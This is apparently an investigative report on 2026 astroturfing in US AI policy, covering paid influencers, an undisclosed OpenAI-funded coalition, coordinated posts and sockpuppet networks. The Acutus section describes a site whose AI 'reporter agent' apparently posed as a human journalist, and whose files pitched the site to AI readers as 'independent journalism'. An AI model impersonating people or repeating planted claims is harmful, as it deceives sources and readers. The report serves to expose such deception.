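Legislators pay attention to what voters seem to want as well as to threats of spending. Several campaigns in 2026 made support for the AI industry's positions look more spontaneous than it was. Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, used adverts to recruit supporters it called "grassroots", and its marketing agency offered influencers money to talk about China. OpenAI funded a child-safety coalition that some groups joined without knowing about the funding. More than 80 influencers on X probably earned money from posts that linked to articles about AI, though most of the clients are unknown. Nearly all the speakers in these cases were real people or organisations, whereas some other campaigns invented reporters and activists.

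### A "grassroots" list at about a dollar a name

In early 2026, Build American AI was promoting a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that most of them probably came from adverts asking people for their contact details. By the beginning of March, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on these adverts, which had received 10 to 12 million views.

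If the adverts produced 500,000 names, each name cost between $1.00 and $1.20, and about one view in every 20 to 24 led to a sign-up. That rate would be high for online advertising, so some names may have come from elsewhere. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had close to a million names, but they did not say what the additional names cost.

Election filings show that Leading the Future had given the nonprofit $500,000 by the end of 2025, roughly what the adverts cost. NOTUS reported a gift ten times as large, but the $500,000 figure fits the super PAC's accounts much better.

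The adverts asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Some could have attracted people who want more regulation. One read "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to support the president's call for "a national standard", which could mean a strict law or a very weak one. Build American AI's website gave supporters a letter to send to legislators, which read "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Other adverts openly opposed "state-by-state AI rules". A person who signed up because they wanted Congress to restrain AI companies would still have counted as a supporter.

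The model for this kind of list is Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that Coinbase created. It graded candidates on their crypto positions and set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called their representatives. It also made at least four lobbying visits to the Capitol. Transformer argues that there was never a significant bloc of crypto voters, but that the group's membership figures made it hard to report this without a caveat. Politicians could also use the figures to present the industry's demands as the wishes of ordinary people. Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, often gets credit for the strategy.

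Stand With Crypto's chapters and visits are evidence that at least some members cared enough to act, whereas a name on Build American AI's list shows only that someone once filled in a form. Brad Carson of the rival Public First network called the list "vaporware", a term for software that is announced but never delivered. Carson has an interest in dismissing the list, but Build American AI could answer him by publishing how many people on it had written to Congress or attended a meeting.

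The list does not quite qualify as astroturfing, because nobody paid the signers, most of them appear to be real, and the advertising was visible in public data. But it was misleading to call them "grassroots" without mentioning the adverts. Public First Action does something similar when it presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", since its only disclosed corporate donor, Anthropic, is a very large technology company.

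### The child-safety coalition and its sponsor

OpenAI's case involves organisations rather than individual signers, and more was concealed. On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media announced that they would support a single California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, after previously backing competing measures (Common Sense Media, 2026). The act would require AI companies to estimate users' ages and give parents more control, and it would ban adverts aimed at children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that the partnership surprised observers because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed an earlier bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. Governor Newsom had vetoed that bill in October 2025.

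A committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then began asking child-safety groups for endorsements. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI funded the committee entirely and that several of the groups had not known this. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that the coalition did not mention OpenAI in its messages to the groups or on its website. The leader of one nonprofit told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading" and that discovering the truth was "a very grimy feeling".

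According to a summary of the Standard's findings on the blog of Mysterium VPN, a software company, the emails sent in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in legally required small print on an attached flyer, and by March it no longer appeared there. Fourteen organisations were members when the coalition launched on 17 March. Two resigned after learning who was behind it, and another only heard of OpenAI's connection when the Standard called.

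Anyone who searched the state's records could have found the sponsor. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company filed with California in January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI" and others. Ann O'Leary signed it for OpenAI on the 22nd, almost two months before the launch. OpenAI had also publicly announced its support for the measure itself. But small charities don't normally check campaign finance forms before replying to an email about protecting children.

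The omission mattered because the measure would have affected OpenAI's legal exposure. Two California groups objected in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that the measure focused on "severe harms" and so neglected emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. They also feared that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. If it had passed, legislators would have needed a two-thirds majority to strengthen it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue, while at least seven families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

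Common Sense Media wrote the measure, so the proposal was not purely OpenAI's work. It replied to the California groups that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join the coalition after discovering OpenAI's part in it. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* quotes Golin as saying that the company should leave the rules to "advocates and parents and public health professionals". OpenAI funded the coalition, but none of these accounts shows that it paid the members, so the article's headline goes too far in saying that OpenAI funded the nonprofits' work.

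OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment before publication. Gizmodo points out that Sam Altman heads a company that sells age verification, but offers no evidence that this influenced the proposal.

In February, Fairplay (2026) and Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go through with the ballot measure, but in March EPIC and other groups were still asking the company to withdraw it fully. The coalition kept seeking support for the same ideas as legislation. OpenAI later lobbied openly on another bill about young people and AI, SB 1119, by writing to the governor on its own letterhead.

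### Influencers and the message about China

In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency called SM4 offered influencers work for Build American AI. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the influencer industry, received an offer and described the campaign in WIRED in May. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release condemning the campaign, repeats some of the details.

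The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, influencers praised American AI in videos about family routines or personal productivity. The parenting influencer Uche Madson, for example, told 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, explained how AI kept her organised and said "it's important we keep building it here in the US".

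The later phase was about China. Agencies offered rates such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, and an SM4 employee said the clients wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". Creators received suggestions for working this message into videos of themselves cooking or looking after children. One sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", mentioned the speaker's children and their personal data, and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!"

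In its briefing document, Build American AI said that it had been working with "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators, and that it now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and male lifestyle influencers. People in these audiences had less reason to distrust creators they already followed than a group funded by Marc Andreessen, who has supported Trump, and might have distrusted the same message if it had come from the group itself.

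Linke and Madson both labelled their posts as adverts but did not name the advertiser, so viewers could not tell that a political group campaigning for a national AI law had paid for them. The sample script goes further than paid product advice, which can still be an honest opinion, by having the speaker claim to have "just learned" something that an agency had sent them to say.

The offers, the instructions and the failure to name the sponsor are well documented, so this is a clear case of astroturfing. Its scale is less well documented. The posts by the two named influencers date from early April and follow the gentler message of the first phase. None of the accounts includes the number of creators who accepted $5,000 to talk about China, or the number of people who watched. Some creators turned the work down because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to turn lifestyle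 videos into political messages.

OpenAI again denied any connection to the campaign or its sponsors. About Build American AI's response, the Tech Oversight Project says only that a Republican operative answered WIRED's request for comment, and it treats this as evidence that the left-leaning image was false. This is weak evidence because Leading the Future has always employed people from both parties. The influencers' politics may have been sincere.

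A reasonable person can believe that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, and many people believe it without being paid to. The campaign's message would have been unremarkable in an advert that carried Build American AI's name.

### Identical phrases about the AI OVERWATCH Act

Lorenz worked from an agency's offer, but the evidence for a possible campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 was the wording of the posts. Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had introduced the bill in December 2025. It would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The bill received little public attention until conservative influencers suddenly began attacking it on X on 15 January, the day after President Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

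Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* collected posts from about a dozen accounts. The article is by Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that publishes Model Republic and criticizes AI companies. Eight of the accounts wrote about winning or losing "the AI race", and seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power. Three mentioned Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners".

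In the most striking match, two accounts made the same typo, writing "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. The letters look almost the same in many typefaces, but few people would type the wrong one by accident, so the text probably came from a shared source.

Several posts also contained the same mistake, calling the bill a Democratic project. One said that "degenerate Democrats" were sponsoring it, although Mast and every co-sponsor were Republicans. Others suggested that it would help China obtain chips. David Sacks, then at the White House, shared one of the posts with the comment "Correct".

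None of this is evidence of payment. Some phrases, such as "the AI race", are so common that eight people could easily use them independently. The typo and the line about the "Deep State" are much harder to explain that way, but friends and allies also share talking points without being paid. Model Republic accepts that this could have happened.

Influenceable, a marketing firm, is the article's suspect because six of the accounts had links or apparent links to its earlier campaigns. Influenceable had reportedly paid conservative influencers $1,000 or more per post in 2025 to oppose limits on buying soda with food benefits. The overlap makes a paid campaign more likely, but popular conservative accounts tend to post about many of the same subjects anyway.

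Nvidia had the most obvious commercial reason to oppose the bill, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had done so publicly. That makes the company a plausible client but doesn't show that it was one. Nvidia, Influenceable and the influencers did not reply to questions, but Johnston sent the questions on a Friday night and published the next day, so their silence means very little.

According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Mast told "every so-called MAGA influencer being paid to push this garbage" to be embarrassed, and said they had all copied Nvidia's talking points and made the same spelling error. Only two of them had made the error, and no one has shown that Nvidia wrote the text.

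A similar burst of posts against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres began on 22 February. Johnston points out in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that the posts in each episode appeared within 27 hours of one another. A second episode makes coincidence less likely, but adds no information about who, if anyone, paid.

### How shared links led to Urban Legend

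Philip Dowdell's study *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which Model Republic published on 16 November 2026, has better evidence because he could follow links. It connects more than 80 influencers on X to at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and those campaigns to a marketing firm called Urban Legend.

When a reader clicked on one of these influencers' links, this usually happened within an instant:

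1. The short link, made with the service Bitly, sent the reader to an address at mycreator.studio.
2. That address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, so that someone could count the click and credit it to the right person.
3. The reader then arrived at the article, sometimes at an address with a tag that named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

Websites routinely count clicks, but it was notable that influencers with no obvious connection used the same intermediary, which belonged neither to them nor to the sites they were promoting.

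Two things tie the intermediary to Urban Legend. Many of the final addresses listed the firm as the source of the visit, and any that listed another source also listed Urban Legend. In 2022, WIRED had also linked the firm to another web address, exc.to, whose links had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. An influencer who used such links had confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with Urban Legend.

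In its terms for creators, archived from its website in December 2023, Urban Legend promised fees for "Conversions", which can be clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer, Kaya Jones, shared more than 100 of the tracked links and also posted "Wanna be a paid influencer?" with an invitation to join Urban Legend. This evidence makes it very likely that the influencers earned money from their posts, though there is no receipt for any particular post. Urban Legend declined to comment.

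Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with the firm's links, most of them about subjects other than AI. Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the director of the FBI, shared such links until November 2024, apparently before the AI campaigns began.

The AI campaigns took different positions. They most often defended the administration's policy on China and chips, including Nvidia's sales there, or attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" and disloyal to Trump. Others argued against regulation or attacked "AI doomers". Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

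Some of the articles were probably paid for as well. Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells adverts written like articles, published an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China, and the first Urban Legend link to it appeared within two and a half hours. A reader could therefore have followed a paid recommendation to a paid article without learning who paid for either.

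### Why the clients are mostly unknown

A tracking code identifies the influencer and the campaign but not the customer. Urban Legend works for many clients, sometimes with conflicting aims, so its involvement does not reveal who ordered a particular campaign. The evidence for each suspected client is different:

| Suspected client | Evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | One influencer labelled a post as an advert and named the group | Good for that campaign; says little about the others |
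| Innovation Council Action | Campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel | Suggestive, but someone else could have paid to promote them |
| Nvidia | Campaigns promoted its letter on openly available AI models, an interview with Huang, and chip sales to China | Shows that it stood to benefit, not that it paid |

Knowing who benefits from a post is weak evidence of who paid for clicks on it, because the same post can help several parties. An article that praises chip sales to China helps Nvidia, but it also defends a decision by President Trump and brings readers to the website that published it. Any of them, or an ally of theirs, could have paid for the clicks.

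The attacks on OpenAI also make it less likely that one industry client was behind everything. Leading the Future's largest donors include OpenAI's president, so it would be strange for that network to buy articles calling his company "woke". A more natural explanation is that there were several clients with different enemies. Identifying them would require Urban Legend's invoices, or an influencer willing to share the instructions that came with a campaign.

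The five questions from the test for astroturfing give different results for each case:

| Case | Did anyone pay the speakers? | What did someone hide? | Are the speakers real? | Who directed the message? | Known reach | Astroturfing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's list | No | The role of adverts, when it called the list "grassroots" | Mostly, it appears | Build American AI (documented) | 500,000 names, later nearly 1m | Not quite |
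| Child-safety coalition | No evidence that anyone paid members | OpenAI's role, in emails and on the website (documented) | Yes | A committee that OpenAI funded (documented) | 14 organisations | Yes |
| Influencers recruited by SM4 | Yes (documented) | The sponsor's name (documented) | Yes | Build American AI, through SM4 (documented) | 412,000 followers for one account; total unknown | Yes |
| AI OVERWATCH Act posts | Unproven | Perhaps a shared script (inferred) | Yes, though some use pseudonyms | Unknown | About a dozen accounts, the largest with 1.8m followers | Possible |
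| Urban Legend campaigns | Very probably (inferred) | Payment, in most posts (inferred) | Apparently | Mostly unknown clients | Over 80 accounts | Very probably |

### What the law requires of a paid post

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, expects people who endorse a product, such as an influencer recommending headphones, to disclose any payment from the seller where viewers will notice it. But its authority covers commerce, which generally excludes posts about an election or a bill.

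The rule would also work poorly for political posts. The word "ad" is usually enough in a headphone advert because viewers can see the brand and guess who paid. Madson's followers saw a similar label on a message about American AI, but nothing in the message showed that Build American AI had paid for it.

Election law requires adverts to name their sponsor, but the rule mainly covers messages for or against a candidate. Even for those, the FEC has not clearly required influencers to label paid messages on their own accounts, and it cannot write a new rule while it lacks a quorum. Federal lobbying law requires lobbyists to register and report their contacts with officials, but it doesn't require a group to report what it spends on persuading the public to oppose a bill.

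Suppose an influencer accepts $5,000 for each of four posts:

| Post | Must viewers learn about the payment under federal rules? |
|---|---|
| "These headphones are the best I've owned" | Yes |
| "Vote against Smith for Congress" | Unclear for a post on the influencer's own account, though a super PAC must report the spending |
| "Tell Congress to reject the AI OVERWATCH Act" | Generally no |
| "America has to beat China in AI" | Generally no |

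The AI policy campaigns used posts like the last two, so the influencers and their clients may have hidden the payments without breaking any federal law.

Some states have gone further. Texas adopted rules in 2024 that require disclosure of paid political posts, after reports that Influenceable had recruited young influencers to defend Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, during his impeachment. The Texas Ethics Commission's general counsel said that at least one business was built on such payments, and added, "It is not a hypothetical." But a state rule is poorly suited to a national campaign about a bill in Congress, because the client, the agency and the influencer may all be in different states.

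A federal rule could require any paid post about legislation to name the client. The main objection is that Americans have a constitutional right to discuss public issues anonymously. In 1995, in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But nobody had hired her to give that opinion. The court has been more willing to accept disclosure rules when the message is paid for. In *Citizens United*, it upheld the requirement that political adverts name their sponsors.

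Such a rule would apply equally to creators who take money from AI safety groups. It would also need to cover payment by the click, because a law that mentioned only fees for posting would be easy to avoid. Under Urban Legend's terms, for example, influencers earn money only when readers respond to their posts.

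## Which reporters and activists were invented?

Some campaigns invented their speakers, whereas the influencers who hid a sponsor were real people whom readers could look up. In 2026 a news site sent interview requests to critics of the AI industry in the name of a reporter who almost certainly does not exist. Two accounts on X, "John Doomer" and "Doomers are dumb", appeared to take opposite sides on AI, but investigators connected both to Build American AI. More than 400 other accounts posed as ordinary people while defending Nvidia. The evidence that these speakers were fake is mostly strong, but the evidence about who was behind them varies in strength, and people who retold the stories often left out the uncertainty.

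### The email from "Michael Chen"

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an email asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. It was signed "Michael Chen" and came from a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) lists what looked wrong with the email: it gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms, came from a generic address and offered only a "written Q&A". Web searches found no Michael Chen connected with the publication.

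PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, heard from the same reporter before Calvin did. Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that "Michael Chen" emailed in February to ask for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

The Wire by Acutus started on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects including AI policy, Senate races, pharmacies and nuclear energy. It called its work "independent reporting" and mentioned an editorial team, but it named no owner, editor or reporter.

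### How far to trust an AI-text detector

Johnston ran the email and all the articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified the email and 69% of the articles (about 65) as fully AI-generated, and another 28% (about 26) as partly AI-generated. It classified only three articles as human-written.

Detectors sometimes produce false positives, flagging human writing as AI-generated. If people had written all 94 articles, a detector that wrongly flags one human-written article in 100 would have flagged about one. Even an error rate of one in ten would produce only about nine false positives, far fewer than 65.

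That calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If one person wrote the whole site in a stiff style that the detector mistook for AI writing, the detector could have been wrong about every article. Early detectors made mistakes of this kind. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them on essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half. Pangram did far better in a 2025 comparison by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, with almost no false positives or false negatives. Johnston's confidence in its low false-positive rate therefore seems reasonable, though no detector's record guarantees its result on a particular site.

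The result for the email is weaker evidence than the result for the articles, because it concerns one short text and a real reporter might also use AI to draft a message. The "partly AI-generated" articles are also ambiguous, because an article written by a person and polished by AI could get the same label. A detector also gives no information about whether Michael Chen exists.

### What the site's code contained

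The code is stronger evidence because it comes from the site's operators and does not depend on a judgement about style. Many websites send part of their program to each visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. Acutus's included pieces of the private interface for making articles. One form had a field called "AI Background Context", for information the AI should use "when generating questions and writing the story". Two buttons were labelled "Generate Story Draft" and "Regenerate". Other parts mentioned an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", and a notice said that interviews "submitted by the agent" would appear there for review.

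Johnston also found evidence that someone had used this interface. A public address returned the site's story database, including notes on how each piece was made. Some entries kept earlier wording in a field named "aiOriginalText", which suggests that AI wrote it. The database also recorded an automated review, in which AI checked the articles for accurate quotations, sources and newspaper style and proposed corrections. Someone, presumably a human operator, then accepted or dismissed the corrections. The review gave 42 of the 94 articles an overall status of "needs_revision", but Acutus published them anyway.

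According to the timestamps, the median time between the first resolved correction and the last was 44 seconds, and the median time from then to publication was 10 seconds. These figures measure only how fast someone clicked, so an editor could have read each article carefully before resolving all the corrections at once. That seems unlikely, given how many articles the site published that its own software had marked as unfinished.

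The code and the database leave little doubt that AI wrote most of the site. AI may also have done the interviewing, but that is a further inference, and Johnston calls the reconstruction of how the site worked a "best guess". The code shows that Acutus had software for interviews, but not that this software wrote the email to Calvin. A person could have sent it under a false name, though the reporter would be invented either way.

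At least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, believed Acutus's account of itself. He answered the site's questions about skills-based hiring and then described it on LinkedIn as the work of "a number of independent journalists". Many of the other quotations appear to have come from text already on the web. Some articles also cited anonymous Republican strategists whose remarks supported the interest the article favoured.

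Only about 15% of the articles dealt with AI. These criticised Anthropic and the states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI. One targeted John Sherman, a broadcast journalist and AI safety advocate who had said on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. The article named the clients of Sherman's video firm and said that Acutus had asked each one whether it would keep working with the firm. Even if few people read the article, Sherman could have lost work because of the enquiries.

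### The chain to Leading the Future

Acutus did not say who ran it, so Johnston pieced together a connection to Leading the Future from four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Hynes's public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, ran Acutus | Hynes wrote or shared two of the four X posts known to link to the site; many articles suited Novus's clients | Inferred |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus listed it as a client on its website | Documented |
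| Targeted Victory has close ties to Leading the Future | Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| Somebody ordered the AI articles for Leading the Future | The articles made the same arguments as the network | Inferred |

Considerable circumstantial evidence supports the first claim. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and the site published a surprising amount about politics there and in neighbouring Maine. In January it ran an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. The article's internal log listed "PhRMA statements" as a source, but the published text quoted nobody from PhRMA, a drug makers' trade group and Novus client. Another article quoted Hynes praising the governor's housing policy but did not mention any connection between him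 and the site. Hynes also co-founded a New Hampshire news outlet with other Republican operatives in 2010.

All of this would fit with Novus running Acutus for its clients, but much of it might also be found if Novus only placed stories on someone else's site. Johnston's article includes no response from Hynes or Novus.

The fourth claim was the weakest when the article appeared. A client list shows that Targeted Victory hired Novus, but not what the work was or which of Targeted Victory's own clients it was for. Many people who oppose AI regulation make the same arguments as Leading the Future. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports another tie between Targeted Victory and the network, through a nonprofit that the firm created and through Nathan Leamer, who now heads Build American AI. This strengthens the third claim, which was already secure,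 but not the fourth.

Johnston wrote that the super PAC "may be using" Acutus, though the article's headline was the stronger claim that the super PAC "appears to be funding it". Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, described the connections as circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". PauseAI was less careful, writing that the trail of ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI", which requires treating Leading the Future and OpenAI as the same thing.

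### "A third-party vendor used it without our knowledge"

Leading the Future's reply was stronger evidence of the connection than anything in the code. In a post on X that Obsolete quotes, the group said, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". It added that it did not use the site itself, but that apparently "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

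By the network's own account, then, a vendor working for it had used Acutus, so the fourth claim no longer depends only on similar arguments. However, the group did not name the vendor, and "used" could mean that the vendor owned the site, ordered articles from it or merely sent it material. It is also unclear what the vendor was paid to do.

Nobody outside the group can check whether it knew without seeing the contract, the invoices and the vendor's messages. Its ignorance is plausible, because political committees hire firms that hire other firms, and the people at the top may see only a report of results. Even if the reply is true, the network paid for persuasion without finding out how its contractor did it. Obsolete's summary is that Build American AI was caught paying a contractor that used AI "journalists". This is consistent with the reply if the vendor worked for that arm of the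 network, but it does not show that anyone there approved the method.

The site stayed online, but Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, written in August 2026, reported no new articles since the exposure. It still relied on Johnston's evidence for the link to Novus. It said Leading the Future and OpenAI might be telling the truth when they distanced themselves from Acutus, since a donor may know nothing about a dirty trick carried out through layers of firms. Whoever paid, this was astroturfing, because Acutus presented software as independent reporters.

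### "John Doomer" and his opponents

The dispute also involved anonymous accounts on X. In the Acutus article, Johnston complained that one account had used AI-generated posts to make opposition to OpenAI's critics look like a grassroots movement, and had targeted Johnston personally. The article also mentions an account called Doomer Daylight, presumably the same one, which made arguments similar to those of Moffatt, Leamer and Chris Lehane. Similar arguments would not identify the account's owner, and Johnston, as a target, had a personal stake in the question.

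Johnston and Taylor Lorenz revealed two more accounts in a joint investigation published in June 2026. One, "Doomers are dumb", made fun of people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people. Obsolete reports that Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to both accounts.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes the connection more loosely, tying the accounts to "people connected to" the super PAC. Its headline, however, attributes their funding to the super PAC itself. Neither summary specifies whether the connection was a payment, a shared employee or a technical trace. A payment would show who financed the accounts, whereas a shared employee might have acted alone, and neither would show that the group's leaders approved particular posts.

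The posts themselves are better documented. Obsolete quotes Lorenz and Johnston's description of several from "John Doomer":

- a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", in response to a warning about AI
- a comparison of Sam Altman to a caterpillar that kills insects and wears their body parts as armour
- descriptions of people who support AI as "assimilated" and as "organic drone[s]"
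- a claim that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away
- a boast about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the air conditioning in data centres

Some of this could pass for satire, such as the absurd lint plan and the unsubtle name "John Doomer". People have long written satire under invented names, and a parody deceives nobody if its readers recognise it. But a reader who came across the rifle would have had little reason to laugh, and no way to know that the account had a connection to a group on the other side. Build American AI could have kept the joke and avoided the deception by putting its name on the account.

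The Tech Oversight Project calls the posts "false-flag calls for violence". A false flag is an act someone carries out while posing as an opponent, so that the opponent gets the blame. The rifle post glorifies force, but none of the posts described above tells anyone to attack a person, so "calls for violence" overstates them. The motive implied by "false-flag" is an inference. Running one account that plays an extremist and another that mocks extremists looks like an attempt to discredit real critics, and it is hard to think of a better explanation. Instructions to whoever wrote the posts would be direct evidence of that motive.

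The accounts also used pictures of people with Down syndrome in memes mocking the industry's critics. The Tech Oversight Project says almost everyone who spread the network's content was affiliated with Leading the Future, and it names Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's leaders, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. It does not say which posts they shared, so this is not evidence that either of them promoted the rifle. Sharing a post also does not show that they knew who wrote it.

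"John Doomer" published the rifle post two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. Lehane and others blamed the attack on "doomers", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Nothing in these reports suggests that the attacker had seen the post. But it is embarrassing for the industry that some of the language its representatives condemned came from an account reportedly linked to their own political operation.

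### Four hundred defenders of Nvidia

The largest set of invented people came to light after the midterms. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (10 November 2026) identifies more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They claimed to be day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and an artist who sketched in pencil. X listed about 80% of those accounts as US-based but warned, for nearly all of these, that the location might be wrong, which can happen when a user connects through another country.

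From November 2025 the accounts posted thousands of times in Nvidia's favour, mostly to oppose limits on selling AI chips to China. They also attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety and dismissed calls to slow the industry down. They most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports export limits, and dozens of them replied to him more than 100 times in total. Others called members of Congress "Peabrains", and one posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes.

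Some of the accounts repeated each other, which suggests that they were centrally directed. When a newspaper published a damaging story about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, six accounts said in almost the same words that Huang had already ruled out sending the company's newest chips to China. Stronger evidence is that the network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. Few American nurses or day traders hold strong views on both chip exports and a Sudanese militia. The combination would make sense if a business ran the accounts and posted for whoever paid.

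Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Identifying who ran the accounts does not establish who hired them. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. As with the Urban Legend campaigns, the fact that Nvidia benefited does not show that it paid.

### Invented critics of data centres

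Some of the invented speakers criticised the industry. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two groups of accounts, linked to China, that had used ChatGPT to produce political material. One group generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs, and its operators told ChatGPT to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping, and include only President Trump. OpenAI connected the second group to a set of probably fake accounts that spread a false story about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

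OpenAI could read the operators' instructions, which outside investigators could not. It was also one of the targets and has an interest in building data centres. The material was about household bills and tariffs rather than human extinction, and OpenAI did not connect it to any AI safety group.

The investigations described here did not find a fake persona run by an AI safety group. This is limited evidence of good behaviour, because the Midas Project, which exists to scrutinise AI companies, did most of the searching. An equally determined investigation of safety groups might or might not find something.

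### Small audiences and a larger risk

Hardly anyone read The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today describes its traffic as close to zero, and Google searches returned almost nothing about it apart from its own pages and the four posts on X. It was also one of many AI-generated sites. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 of them by the time of the Plagiarism Today article, up from 277 in June 2023. Acutus most clearly misled the people who gave it interviews believing they were talking to a journalist.

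The site could also reach people who weren't counted in its visitor numbers. It offered its articles free to other publishers, and it contained files inviting AI systems to read it. One of these files described the site as "independent journalism". A chatbot might have repeated the site's claims to someone who had never heard of Acutus, but no one has shown that this happened.

"John Doomer" probably had few genuine followers either, if people around Leading the Future did almost all the sharing. Some of the support on the network's side was fake too. According to Obsolete, Johnston documented sexualised bot accounts named "Melanie" that boosted posts from affiliated groups. Views and shares from such accounts make a post look more popular without persuading anyone.

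An invented extremist can do harm even with a small audience, whereas an invented moderate has to persuade many people. A single screenshot of the extremist's rifle picture could reach a reporter or a legislator who is deciding whether to meet AI safety advocates. The advocates would then have to answer for someone they had never heard of, and they could not easily prove that the person was not one of them, because anyone can join a loose movement by saying so.

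The Chinese operation mattered more as a talking point than as persuasion. OpenAI judged its impact negligible, but Wolens (2026) reported that politicians who favour data centres were already blaming foreign interference for hostility to AI. Most Americans who object to a nearby data centre have never seen a post from the operation, but they can now expect someone to suggest that their opinion came from the Chinese government.

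There is no comparable record of anyone using "John Doomer" against a real AI safety group before the account was exposed. The documented political use came after the exposure and was directed against the super PAC Leading the Future. QuitGPT's campaign *Bleeding the Future*, which says it has brought together more than 50 organisations, cites both the account and Acutus in asking politicians to refuse the super PAC's support. The campaign says the super PAC "allegedly" ran the account to frame activists and call for political violence, which is a stronger charge than the posts justify.

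The exposure of the invented activists also makes threats harder to judge. Before June 2026, someone who saw a violent post from a self-described opponent of AI would probably have taken it as sincere. Now they could reasonably wonder whether a political consultant wrote it, so a genuine threat could get less attention.

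## Are the warnings about AI catastrophe a donor-funded campaign?

A few rich donors pay for most of the organised work on catastrophic risk from AI, and since 2025 some of their money has gone to video creators. Critics of "doomers" are right about this, and the donors publish many of the grants themselves. There is much weaker evidence for the further claim that this money made Americans distrust AI. The largest known grants went to research, and Americans were already wary of AI before most of the paid videos appeared.

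### The charge and the map behind it

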